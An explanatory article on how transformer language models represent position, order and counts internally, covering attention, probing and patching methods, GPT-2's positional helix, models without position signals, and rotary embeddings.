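# How language models represent position, order and counting internally

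## How text reaches the model, and what it means to represent a position

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To continue a numbered list, break a line at the right width or answer which of two people spoke first, the model has to work out where each piece is, what order the pieces came in, and how many of something there have been. It does this using patterns in long lists of numbers, which developed during training, rather than the index or counter variable a programmer would use. Finding those patterns is the work of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations rather than only its inputs and outputs.

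Almost all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. Earlier recurrent networks processed a sentence one word at a time, so they computed in word order. A transformer processes all the pieces of a text in parallel. This makes training much faster, but the order of computation no longer gives the order of the words, so the designers had to add position information separately.

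### Tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into chunks called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with an ID number. Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens* gives the example "The tokenizer rocks.", which has three words and twenty characters but becomes five tokens: "The", " token", "izer", " rocks" and the full stop. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token for ordinary English, but spelling, capitals and even a leading space can change the split, and different models split text differently.

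The model receives token IDs, and an ID does not spell out its token. So a question about the tenth word, or about the number of letters in a line, concerns units that the model never receives. The tutorial says this is why older models had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry".

### The working parts

The model looks up a learned vector for each ID, the token's embedding (4,096 numbers is a common size in open-weight models). From then on it keeps one vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

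$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that information written into the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, whether or not anything reads it. This matters when looking for a count, because the model may not use a count found in the stream. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities of the next token.

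Attention heads are the only components that move information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Loosely, the query encodes what would be useful at this token, the key encodes what kind of thing a token holds, and the value is what the head copies if the two match. For token $i$ the head computes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

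where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The exponentials and the division are the softmax, which makes the weights positive and forces them to sum to one. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores would push the softmax into a region where training barely moves it. A last matrix maps $o_i$ back to the size of the residual stream.

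The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In practice the model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the original transformer, this expanded the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and then reduced it back to 512. An MLP can therefore only use information about the surrounding text that was already in the input vector or came through an attention head.

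Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one even when no token holds anything useful. In trained models, the surplus weight mostly goes to the first token, usually a meaningless start-of-text marker. This is called the attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied a head in Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model from Google, that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the start marker, whose value vector is very short, so it adds almost nothing to the stream. They think the attention sink helps by slowing the mixing of information between tokens. When they changed one word of a prompt ("greatest" to "best"), the effect spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start marker.

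About 80% of the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks, by the same group's measure. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which 46.7% of attention went to the first token, averaged over layers. Sinks are also hard to design away. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), engineers added a dedicated learnable sink, but the first token still acted as a sink in several heads. Heavy attention to the start of a text is therefore poor evidence that a head is retrieving anything from there.

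### "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog"

Take away the mask, give the model no position signal, and let it make its prediction at the full stop that ends each of these sentences. (Ignore the leading space that a real tokenizer would attach to a word inside the sentence.) The query at the full stop is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the full stop's own vector. The keys and values of "dog", "bites" and "man" are also the same in both. Suppose the weights come out as 0.4 on "dog", 0.2 on "bites", 0.3 on "man" and 0.1 on the full stop. Then the head's output is

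$$0.4\,v_{\text{dog}} + 0.2\,v_{\text{bites}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{man}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{stop}}$$

whoever did the biting, since a sum has no order.

Adding more layers does not help the model tell the two word orders apart. The same argument applies at every token, so "dog" leaves the attention layer with the same vector whether it bites or gets bitten. The MLP processes each vector separately, so the next layer receives the same set of vectors for either order. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this as $\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$, where $X$ holds the token vectors as rows and $P$ is any reshuffling of the rows, which means that shuffling the input only shuffles the output. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) makes the same point about a prediction read at the fourth token, which does not change when the first two tokens are swapped.

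The causal mask makes the two sentences distinguishable, because "bites" can draw on "dog" in one and only on "man" in the other. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) starts from the fact that transformers with this mask can learn position without any other positional signal. Most models also receive an explicit signal. Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent vector to each embedding. Rotary embeddings, now the usual choice, rotate queries and keys so that the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

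### Position, order, count and length

"Where a token stands" covers several different quantities. Here are some of them for the tutorial's sentence.

| Token | Absolute position | Distance to the full stop | Characters so far | Words completed | Letters "e" so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| " token" | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| "izer" | 3 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| " rocks" | 4 | 1 | 19 | 3 | 3 |
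| "." | 5 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 3 |

Absolute position is a token's place counted from the start of the text. Relative position is the distance between two tokens, such as the two steps from " token" to " rocks". Order is only the fact that " token" comes first, which a model could represent without any information about how far apart the two are. Subtracting absolute positions gives distances, and the sign of a distance gives the order, but order isn't enough to work out distances, and distances aren't enough to work out absolute positions.

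A running count is the number of items so far, here the letters "e". The total is the number in the whole text, so the two are equal at the full stop. At "izer" the running count is already three, but the mask blocks information from later tokens, so the model can't determine at that token whether three is the total. Length is the total number of units in the text, and it depends on the unit (five tokens, twenty characters or three words).

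Within one text, nearly all the quantities in the table rise together, so a value inside the model that rises as the text goes on might be tracking any of them.

### Tools for looking inside

The most common tool is the probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's activations. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = Wh + b$ from an activation vector $h$. To look for a running count, researchers collect these vectors from many texts, label each with the true count, fit $W$ and $b$, and test the probe on new texts. Success shows that the count is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this problem as a disconnect between the probe and the original model. If the probe fails, the count may still be present in a form too complicated for that probe to read. A more flexible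 probe might find it, but might also compute the count itself instead of reading it from the activations. One check is to train an identical probe on random labels and measure how much better the original performs on the real ones.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Averaging the activations for each count and plotting the averages along the top two or three directions shows whether the counts form a line, a curve or no recognisable shape. The plot does not show whether the model uses that structure, and a direction with little variance may still strongly affect the output.

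The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer's output, as if the computation stopped there. It can show the token "7" becoming more likely from layer to layer. It will miss a count stored in a different format, because it relies on middle layers using the same format as the last one.

Sparse features come from a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Many entries have a recognisable meaning, so the method can find quantities that nobody thought to label. But the dictionary is an approximation with known faults. For example, one concept can split into several features, and retraining with another random seed can give different features (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

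All of these only read. To find out what an activation does, one has to change it.

Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. A finer version removes only the direction $w$ that a probe has found:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

If removing the direction makes the model worse at counting, something in that direction mattered, provided that removing a random direction does less harm. If nothing changes, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't use the direction, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

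Patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. For example, researchers might run the model on one input with five items and another with eight, copy an activation from the second run into the first, and let the computation continue. If the answer moves from five towards eight, the copied activation carries something that affects the answer. However, the copied vector also carries much information other than the count, and the result holds only for the chosen layer and token.

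### Three grades of evidence

Saying that a model "represents" a position or a count can mean three things, each stronger than the one before. The first is that the quantity is decodable, so a probe can read it. The second is that it affects the output, so altering it changes the answer as predicted. The third is that an identified mechanism uses it, so researchers can say which components write it, which read it, and how this produces the answer.

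Decodability alone can be badly misleading. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors and trained a classifier to predict from that average which of eight length bands the sentence fell in. The classifier was right 45% to 65% of the time, against 20% for always guessing the most common band, although an average should not show how many items went into it. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so the result does not depend mainly on some words being more common in longer sentences.

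The classifier could probably read sentence length from the averaged word vectors because the norm of the average shrinks as the number of words grows. If word vectors scatter independently around zero, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the average of $n$ of them has an expected squared norm of $d\sigma^2/n$, so four times as many words roughly halve the norm. Adi and colleagues take this to be one of the main reasons the classifier worked. Rescaling all the averages to the same norm should therefore remove much of the signal. Adi and colleagues' word-order classifier could tell which of two words came first 70% of the time, even though the averages contain no order, plausibly because some words usually precede others in English.

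*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reproduces the effect in a controlled experiment. The researchers built representations that lacked a given concept. Their probe scored about 50%, or chance, when the concept was unrelated to a feature that was present, and the score rose as they made the two more correlated. A probe for a running count could succeed in the same way by reading absolute position. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe where position does not predict the count, for instance on texts of equal length with different numbers of items. *RepProbe* (2026), which tests whether video models can count repeated actions, includes a similar check. A linear probe gave the count more accurately than the model's own answer did, so the researchers tested whether the probe was reading the clip's duration or the scene instead.

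A probe may correctly read a quantity from activations that don't affect the model's answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave six open-weight models strings of identical items to count. A linear readout at the last token of the prompt recovered the running count at every depth they probed. But when they moved the activation along the readout's direction to the value for a different count, the answer stayed the same almost everywhere. Shifting the activations across the items at middle depth did change the answer in three of the six models. The result of a causal test on the same quantity can therefore depend on where in the network it is applied.

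An activation can also affect a model's output when probes decode it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which reads patches of an image as its tokens, to count up to ten objects. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token's activation with one from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on object tokens, yet copying one object's token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. The token did not carry an exact count, though, since copying it from a three-object image also changed the answer only to two. Further experiments are therefore needed to determine what an activation represents, even when it is known to affect the output.

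The induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, is a small example of an identified mechanism. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model predicts C. A head in the first layer copies information from each token to the next, so the vector at C contains information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer forms a query that matches this information, attends to C and raises its probability. The circuit uses the simplest form of relative position, "one token back", and we know which head writes this information, which head reads it and how it affects the prediction. Explanations this complete are rare in large models. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours in large models run along several redundant paths, so a circuit can account for most of a behaviour while components outside it handle the remaining cases.

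## Absolute position: added vectors and the causal mask

In the 2017 transformer, position enters as a second vector, which the model adds to each token's embedding before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues built this vector from sine and cosine waves. If the vector has $d$ entries, those for position $p$ come in $d/2$ pairs:

$$\big(\sin \omega_i p,\; \cos \omega_i p\big), \qquad \omega_i = 10000^{-2i/d}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, \tfrac{d}{2}-1 .$$

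Each sine-cosine pair is a point on a circle, like the tip of a clock hand that turns by $\omega_i$ radians per token. With $d = 512$ there are 256 hands. The fastest completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 60,000. Neighbouring tokens differ mainly in the positions of the fast hands, which soon repeat. The slow hands hardly move from one token to the next, but they distinguish the start of a long text from its end.

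Moving $k$ tokens along turns each hand by the angle $k\omega_i$, wherever in the text the move starts. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* derives this from the angle-addition formulas (*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026)), which in matrix form give

$$\begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega_i(p+k) \\ \cos \omega_i(p+k) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega_i k & \sin \omega_i k \\ -\sin \omega_i k & \cos \omega_i k \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega_i p \\ \cos \omega_i p \end{pmatrix}.$$

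The matrix depends on $k$ but not $p$, so a shift in position is a rotation. *CAPE* (2021) writes the pairs as complex numbers, so a shift by $m$ tokens is one fixed operation applied $m$ times.

The dot product of the vectors for positions $m$ and $n$ is $\sum_i \cos \omega_i (m-n)$. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) points out that this depends only on the distance between them. It is therefore the same for three tokens back and three tokens ahead. But if a head's query matrix rotates the position vector back by $k$ tokens, the score becomes $\sum_i \cos \omega_i(m-k-n)$, which is largest at $n = m-k$, so the head attends $k$ tokens back. Vaswani and colleagues chose sine waves because they expected models to learn this kind of attention easily.

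The peak is blunt, though. With $d = 512$, a position one token off still scores about 97% of the maximum, so a head needs large weights to pick out exactly one token. The position vector $p_m$ also shares its space with the token embedding $x_m$. If $M$ combines the query and key matrices, the score is

$$(x_m + p_m)^\top M (x_n + p_n) = x_m^\top M x_n + x_m^\top M p_n + p_m^\top M x_n + p_m^\top M p_n ,$$

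and only the last term depends on position alone.

### Learned tables and the GPT-2 helix

The alternative to sine waves is a table with one trainable vector per position. Vaswani and colleagues tried both on English-to-German translation, and the model with the table scored 25.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 25.8 with sine waves. They kept the sine waves because these might extend to texts longer than any in training, whereas a table has no vectors for positions past its last row.

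GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a table of 1,024 position vectors, each with 768 numbers in the smallest version. Nothing in the design makes neighbouring rows similar, but after training the rows lie along a helix, and three directions account for about 90% of their variance. The first and last rows lie off the curve, and the helix is much less clear in the largest version. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) found that the pattern persists in GPT-2's intermediate layers and appears in every pairing of the top six principal directions, so a three-dimensional plot leaves some of it out.

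The table also keeps largely clear of the token embeddings. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports a maximum cosine similarity of 0.15 between a token embedding and a position vector, where 0 means a right angle. Past the first 100 positions or so, the position vectors also have fairly steady norms. Gibson's explanation for why this helps involves the rescaling step before attention, which divides the summed vector by its length. For a token embedding $x$ and position vector $p$ at right angles, that length is

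$$\lVert x + p \rVert = \sqrt{\lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert p \rVert^2} .$$

If $\lVert p \rVert$ is about the same at every position, the rescaling shrinks a given word by the same factor wherever it appears. If the norms varied, the strength of the word's own signal would depend on its position.

It is less clear why the rows form a helix. A straight line would also put them in order, but if it ran out from the origin, rescaling would squash the differences between points along it. A winding curve can fit many distinct points at similar distances from the origin. Circles and helices also appear in models' representations of days of the week and numbers.

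Not every model has this shape. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, computed the cosine similarity between rows of the tables in several model families. In GPT-2, the similarity rises and falls periodically with distance, as expected of a helix. Among Meta's OPT models, the 350-million-parameter version shows the same pattern, but the 125-million version and the larger ones do not. Small versions of Galactica, a family trained on academic papers, are periodic, but in the 6.7-billion version similarity mostly falls with distance. Training data also seems to matter. A GPT-2-style model trained on Python code has a different period from GPT-2's, and GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience articles show only a weak decline in similarity over the first 450 tokens.

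Luo and Love doubt that the waves reflect structure in text, because the peaks fall in different places in different models. They leave open whether the waves are useful or a by-product of training, but transformers can evidently learn language well without them.

### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

Many heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the previous token. They form the first half of the induction circuit, which copies earlier text. The obvious explanation is that such a head uses the current token's position vector to compute the vector for the previous position, then attends to the token with that vector.

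A simple test counts against this. It replaces each block of ten neighbouring rows in the table with their average, so that ten consecutive tokens share one position vector. A head relying on the table could no longer distinguish the last of the ten from the others. In GPT-2 small, the main previous-token heads still attend to the right token, and the output hardly changes. Performance begins to break down only with blocks of about 50 or 100 rows.

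So the exact order of neighbours must come from somewhere else, and the causal mask is the obvious candidate. Some early heads attend roughly evenly to all the tokens so far, and their output depends on how many tokens the mask lets them attend to. Feeding the model one word repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector isolates the position information in the residual stream at each layer. By layer 2 (counting from zero), this information forms a new helix in nearly the same three-dimensional space as the position table's helix, but with a different shape.

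Head 2 in layer 2 uses this second helix, but its raw scores rise steadily with position instead of peaking at the previous token. The one exception is a dip at the current token, because the head gives low scores to tokens that match it. The causal mask removes all later tokens, so the previous token has the highest remaining score.

Suppose the head is at token 8 and the raw scores of tokens 1 to 7 are 1 to 7. Token 8 would score 8, but the dip lowers its score to 4. After the softmax, token 7 gets 61% of the attention, token 6 gets 23% and token 8 gets 3%. This mechanism should fail when a word occurs twice in a row, because the dip then also lowers the previous token's score. These heads do have trouble with repeated tokens.

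Head 11 in layer 4 is far more precise, putting about a hundred times as much attention on the previous token as on everything else. It seems to combine the outputs of the earlier, less precise heads. Averaging the stream's position information in blocks of ten just before layer 2 badly damages the head in that layer, but doing the same just before layer 4 has little effect on head 11. Head 11 is disrupted, however, when every fifth token is prevented from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, even with the position table left intact.

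The head's output also affects copying. In one prompt, GPT-2 small gave "turtle" a 99% probability of following "ninja". Redirecting head 11 so that "pirate" appeared to follow "ninja", and doubling the head's output, moved 65% of the probability to "pirate". Without the doubling, little changed, probably because the rougher heads still supplied the correct order. All these interventions were tested on only one small model and a handful of prompts.

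### Position in the activations and in single neurons

Looking only at the table therefore misses much of what a model represents about position. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separated position from content at every layer by averaging. They wrote the vector at position $t$ of text $c$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t} .$$

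Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is what position $t$ adds on average across texts, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is what text $c$ adds on average across its positions, and the residual is the remainder. One can split any set of vectors this way, but in GPT-2, BERT (an encoder from Google), BLOOM and Llama 2, the $\mathrm{pos}_t$ vectors lie near a smooth curve in a few dimensions, almost at right angles to the $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ vectors.

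GPT-2 changes the position vectors from its table as they pass through the layers. Song and Zhong found that the average norm of the model's vectors grows more than a hundredfold through the network, and that vectors in layer 0 are nearly at right angles to those in layer 1. In the last few layers, the positional curve may collapse into fewer dimensions.

Single neurons can respond to position as well. A neuron in this sense is one entry of the expanded vector inside an MLP. In the OPT models, the MLP sets negative entries to zero, so each neuron is either on or off. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran texts of 2,048 tokens through OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. For each neuron they recorded $f_p$, how often it was on at position $p$, and $f$, how often it was on overall, and computed the mutual information between its state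 and the position:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[ f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

A neuron's score is zero if the neuron is on equally often at every position. Voita and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 0.05 on encyclopaedia articles, mathematics problems and code.

Some neurons were on in certain ranges of positions and off in others, regardless of the text. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten such neurons have similar patterns, each shifted from the last, and together they cover all the positions without redundancy. An MLP could therefore estimate a token's position from which of the ten are on. This model is one of those whose position table lacks GPT-2's periodic pattern by Luo and Love's measure, so neurons evidently don't need a periodic pattern in the table to switch on and off repeatedly.

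In OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, these alternating neurons are the most common kind of position neuron. The larger models have none, and their position neurons follow broader patterns, such as being off throughout one part of the text. Voita and colleagues take this to mean that larger models rely less on exact absolute position. They may be right, but they recorded neurons without switching any off. A larger model could also spread the same information over many neurons, none of which would be detected on its own.

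They also trained two 125-million-parameter models, one with the usual position vectors and one with no position signal. The second still developed neurons that depended strongly on position, though none that alternated.

### Models with no position signal

A transformer with no explicit position signal (NoPE) can predict text almost as well as ordinary models. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares 1.3-billion-parameter models that differ only in their position signal. The measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The NoPE model was slightly worse than the others, at 13.10, against 13.05 with a learned table, 12.93 with sine waves and 12.51 with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

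They then trained a probe on each layer to predict a token's position from 0 to 1,023. At the bottom of the NoPE model, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers the probes could predict position, and by the middle layers they did about as well as those on the model with a position table. Their predictions were accurate near the start of a text and less precise further on.

When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a given token, the NoPE model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model depends on order, but not that it uses the absolute position the probe can decode.

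"Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information" proposes that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens come before each one. The paper tests this with encoders, which fill in masked-out words and attend in both directions, without a causal mask. An encoder with no position signal had a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 for encoders that had one.

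The simplest way to get position from the mask takes a single head. Suppose its queries are all zero. Every score is then zero, and at token $t$ the softmax gives each of the $t$ visible tokens a weight of $1/t$. Now suppose that, along some direction, the first token's value is 1 and every other token's is 0. The first token could be a start-of-text marker, which has an embedding of its own. The head's output along that direction is

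$$\frac{1}{t}\cdot 1 + \frac{t-1}{t}\cdot 0 = \frac{1}{t} ,$$

which is 1 at the first token, 0.5 at the second and 0.1 at the tenth.

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that the first layer of a NoPE model can recover absolute positions, and that later layers can turn these into relative ones. For example, suppose the stream holds each token's position and a constant 1. A later layer could then give the token at position $i$ the query $(1, -i)$ and the token at position $j$ the key $(j, 1)$. Their dot product is $j - i$, the signed distance between the tokens. Both theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

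The difference in $1/t$ between neighbouring tokens shrinks as $t$ grows. It is about 0.009 between tokens 10 and 11, and about 0.000001 between tokens 1,000 and 1,001. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) notes that telling neighbours apart therefore requires ever larger weights as the text grows, a problem that a table of separate vectors avoids.

The mask leaves a trace of position even before training. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, studied a transformer with random weights and random input vectors. Small random weights make all the attention scores close to zero, so every head attends almost evenly. Each output is then an average of $m$ unrelated vectors at position $m$, and averages shrink as they include more terms, just as Adi and colleagues'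 averaged word vectors did. If the weights have standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of each output entry is

$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m} .$$

With GPT-2's initial settings ($d = 768$, $\sigma = 0.02$), this value is about 0.094 at the first token and a hundredth of that at the hundredth token. Chi and colleagues think probes do worse on late positions because the curve flattens. In a trained NoPE model, the lowest layer still followed the predicted curve closely, but higher layers did not.

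Their derivation only works if the tokens differ. In a NoPE model with no start marker, a text that repeats one token gives all positions the same vector at each layer, because the average of identical vectors is that same vector. The model therefore cannot count the repetitions. A distinct first token makes the vectors differ across positions, as in the $1/t$ example.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* proposes a different signal, the similarity between nearby vectors. An even average of the first 10 token vectors shares most of its content with an even average of the first 11. If the token vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between averages of the first $m$ and the first $n$ tokens (with $m < n$) is $\sqrt{m/n}$. The similarity is 0.95 for 10 and 11 tokens, and 0.71 for 10 and 20.

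The researchers trained small six-layer models to add, reverse digits, find a digit and recover a reordering. They then measured how often each signal put positions in the right order, where chance is 0.5. In the last layer of the trained models, vector similarity scored between 0.76 and 0.85. The variance signal scored between 0.43 and 0.85, and was near chance on two of the four tasks. Similarity was also the better input for a position probe in almost all layers. Neither signal was exact, but the models solved their tasks almost perfectly, so they must have been using something more. How trained NoPE models compute position is still understood in less detail than how GPT-2's previous-token heads work. This matters in practice because some long-context models now include NoPE layers.

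The mask also affects models that have a position signal. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) examines models with rotary embeddings, whose attention scores by design depend only on relative position. Heads in these models can still carry absolute position, partly because the softmax covers more tokens at each step, starting from a first token that can attend only to itself. The researchers removed the mask without retraining. They attributed to the mask the absolute-position information that disappeared, and to the residual stream the information that remained. This split is approximate because removing the mask also changes the network's activations.

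### How long absolute position lasts

Encoders have no causal mask to supply position information, which makes it easier to see what the explicit signal contributes. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained four six-layer encoders on about 22 billion tokens. The first used a learned position table, the second used a learned bias on attention scores that depended on distance, and the third used rotary embeddings. The fourth also used the distance bias, but kept position in 48 numbers separate from the 720 that represented content and were used to make the prediction.

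The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes for absolute position, fitted on 400 texts of 512 tokens and tested on 100 others. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average position.

| Position signal | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
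| Distance bias | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Rotary | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Separate position numbers | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | not probed |

The paper's text gives 0.34 instead of 0.24 for the learned table's last layer. The two relative schemes act only inside attention and add no position vector to the stream, so their low scores are not surprising. Probes that predicted which sentence a token belonged to gave almost the same results.

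Probes predicted a token's position within its sentence in all four models, with $R^2$ between 0.68 and 0.80 at the best layers. In the fourth model, the 48 position numbers were almost useless for this ($R^2$ of about 0.06), while the content numbers worked as well as the whole vector. The probe presumably relied on differences between words that tend to begin sentences and words that tend to end them.

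A plausible cause of the learned table's sharp drop in the last layer is that this layer's output has to predict a missing word, and position may interfere. To test this, Lequeu and colleagues retrained the fourth model so that it used all its numbers to predict the word. Absolute position was then much harder to read in the last layer, while earlier layers stayed about the same. The comparison is imperfect because the original version doesn't train the last layer's position numbers.

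Causal models also lose position information in their final layers. Haviv and colleagues saw a marked drop there in all their models, whatever the position signal. A probe applied only to the last layer can therefore miss position information that earlier layers held.

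## Relative position: how rotary embeddings encode distance

The induction circuit has to look one token back whether it is at token 10 or token 10,000. A model with a position table has to work out that offset from absolute positions, which takes GPT-2 small several layers. Rotary embeddings (RoPE) instead make distance available inside every attention head. Each head rotates its queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions just before comparing them, and does not rotate the values.

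### The rotary score

Split a query and a key, each with $d$ numbers, into $d/2$ pairs. Each pair is an arrow in a plane, with a length and an angle. Pair $r$ has its own frequency $\omega_r$, in radians per token, and at position $p$ the head turns the arrow by $p\,\omega_r$. The matrix for a turn by angle $\phi$ is

$$R(\phi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\phi & -\sin\phi \\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi \end{pmatrix}.$$

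For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, one pair contributes

$$\big(R(i\omega)\,q\big)^\top \big(R(j\omega)\,k\big) = q^\top R(i\omega)^\top R(j\omega)\, k = q^\top R\big((j-i)\,\omega\big)\, k .$$

The last step works because transposing a rotation reverses it and the angles of successive rotations add, so the result depends only on the difference $j-i$. If the query's arrow starts $\alpha$ radians ahead of the key's, the same contribution is $\lVert q\rVert \lVert k\rVert \cos\big(\alpha + (i-j)\,\omega\big)$. The full score is the sum of these contributions over all pairs, divided by $\sqrt{d}$ as usual.

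For a pair with $\omega = 0.5$, $q = (2, 0)$ and $k = (1, 1)$, the dot product without rotation is 2. With the query at position 10 and the key at position 8, the query's arrow turns to 5 radians, and the key's, which starts at 0.785, turns to 4.785. They are now 0.215 radians apart, so the pair contributes $2 \times \sqrt{2} \times \cos 0.215 \approx 2.76$. At positions 110 and 108, both arrows have turned a further 50 radians, so the contribution is the same. With the query at position 10 and the key at position 4, the angle between the arrows is 2.215 radians and the contribution is $-1.70$. The same two vectors therefore raise the score at a distance of two tokens and lower it at a distance of six.

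The frequencies follow the formula of the 2017 sine waves, $\omega_r = b^{-2r/d}$, with $r$ running from 0 to $d/2-1$. The base $b$ was originally 10,000, and Llama 3 uses 500,000. With that larger base, 128 rotary dimensions and a text of 32,768 tokens, the 64 pairs turn at very different speeds:

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Turns in 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $r=0$ (fastest) | 6.3 | 5,215 |
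| $r=16$ | 167 | 196 |
| $r=32$ | 4,443 | 7.4 |
| $r=48$ | 118,000 | 0.28 |
| $r=63$ (slowest) | 2,560,000 | 0.013 |

The slowest 22 pairs never complete a turn.

### Does attention fade with distance?

ALiBi, the main contrasting scheme, subtracts a distance penalty from the attention score instead of rotating queries and keys. The score for a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} - s\,(i-j)$, where $s > 0$ is a fixed slope, so of two tokens with identical keys, the nearer one always gets more attention.

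The designers of rotary embeddings argued that their scheme also makes attention scores decay with distance, and many later papers repeated this as the reason it works. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is probably not the main reason. The decay appears if every entry of every query and key is 1. All the arrows then start aligned, and the score before scaling is $2\sum_r \cos \omega_r(i-j)$. This is largest at distance zero and tends to fall as the fast pairs move out of alignment.

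If the entries are independent Gaussian random numbers instead, the expected score is zero at every distance, because rotating such a vector does not change its distribution. Barbero and colleagues also repeated a single random query and a single random key at every position, and again saw no clear decay. So the decay depends on the arrows starting aligned. Arrows that start apart can come together as the distance grows, as in the example above, where the contribution rose from 2 at distance zero to 2.76 at distance two. For any non-zero query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose score peaks at that distance.

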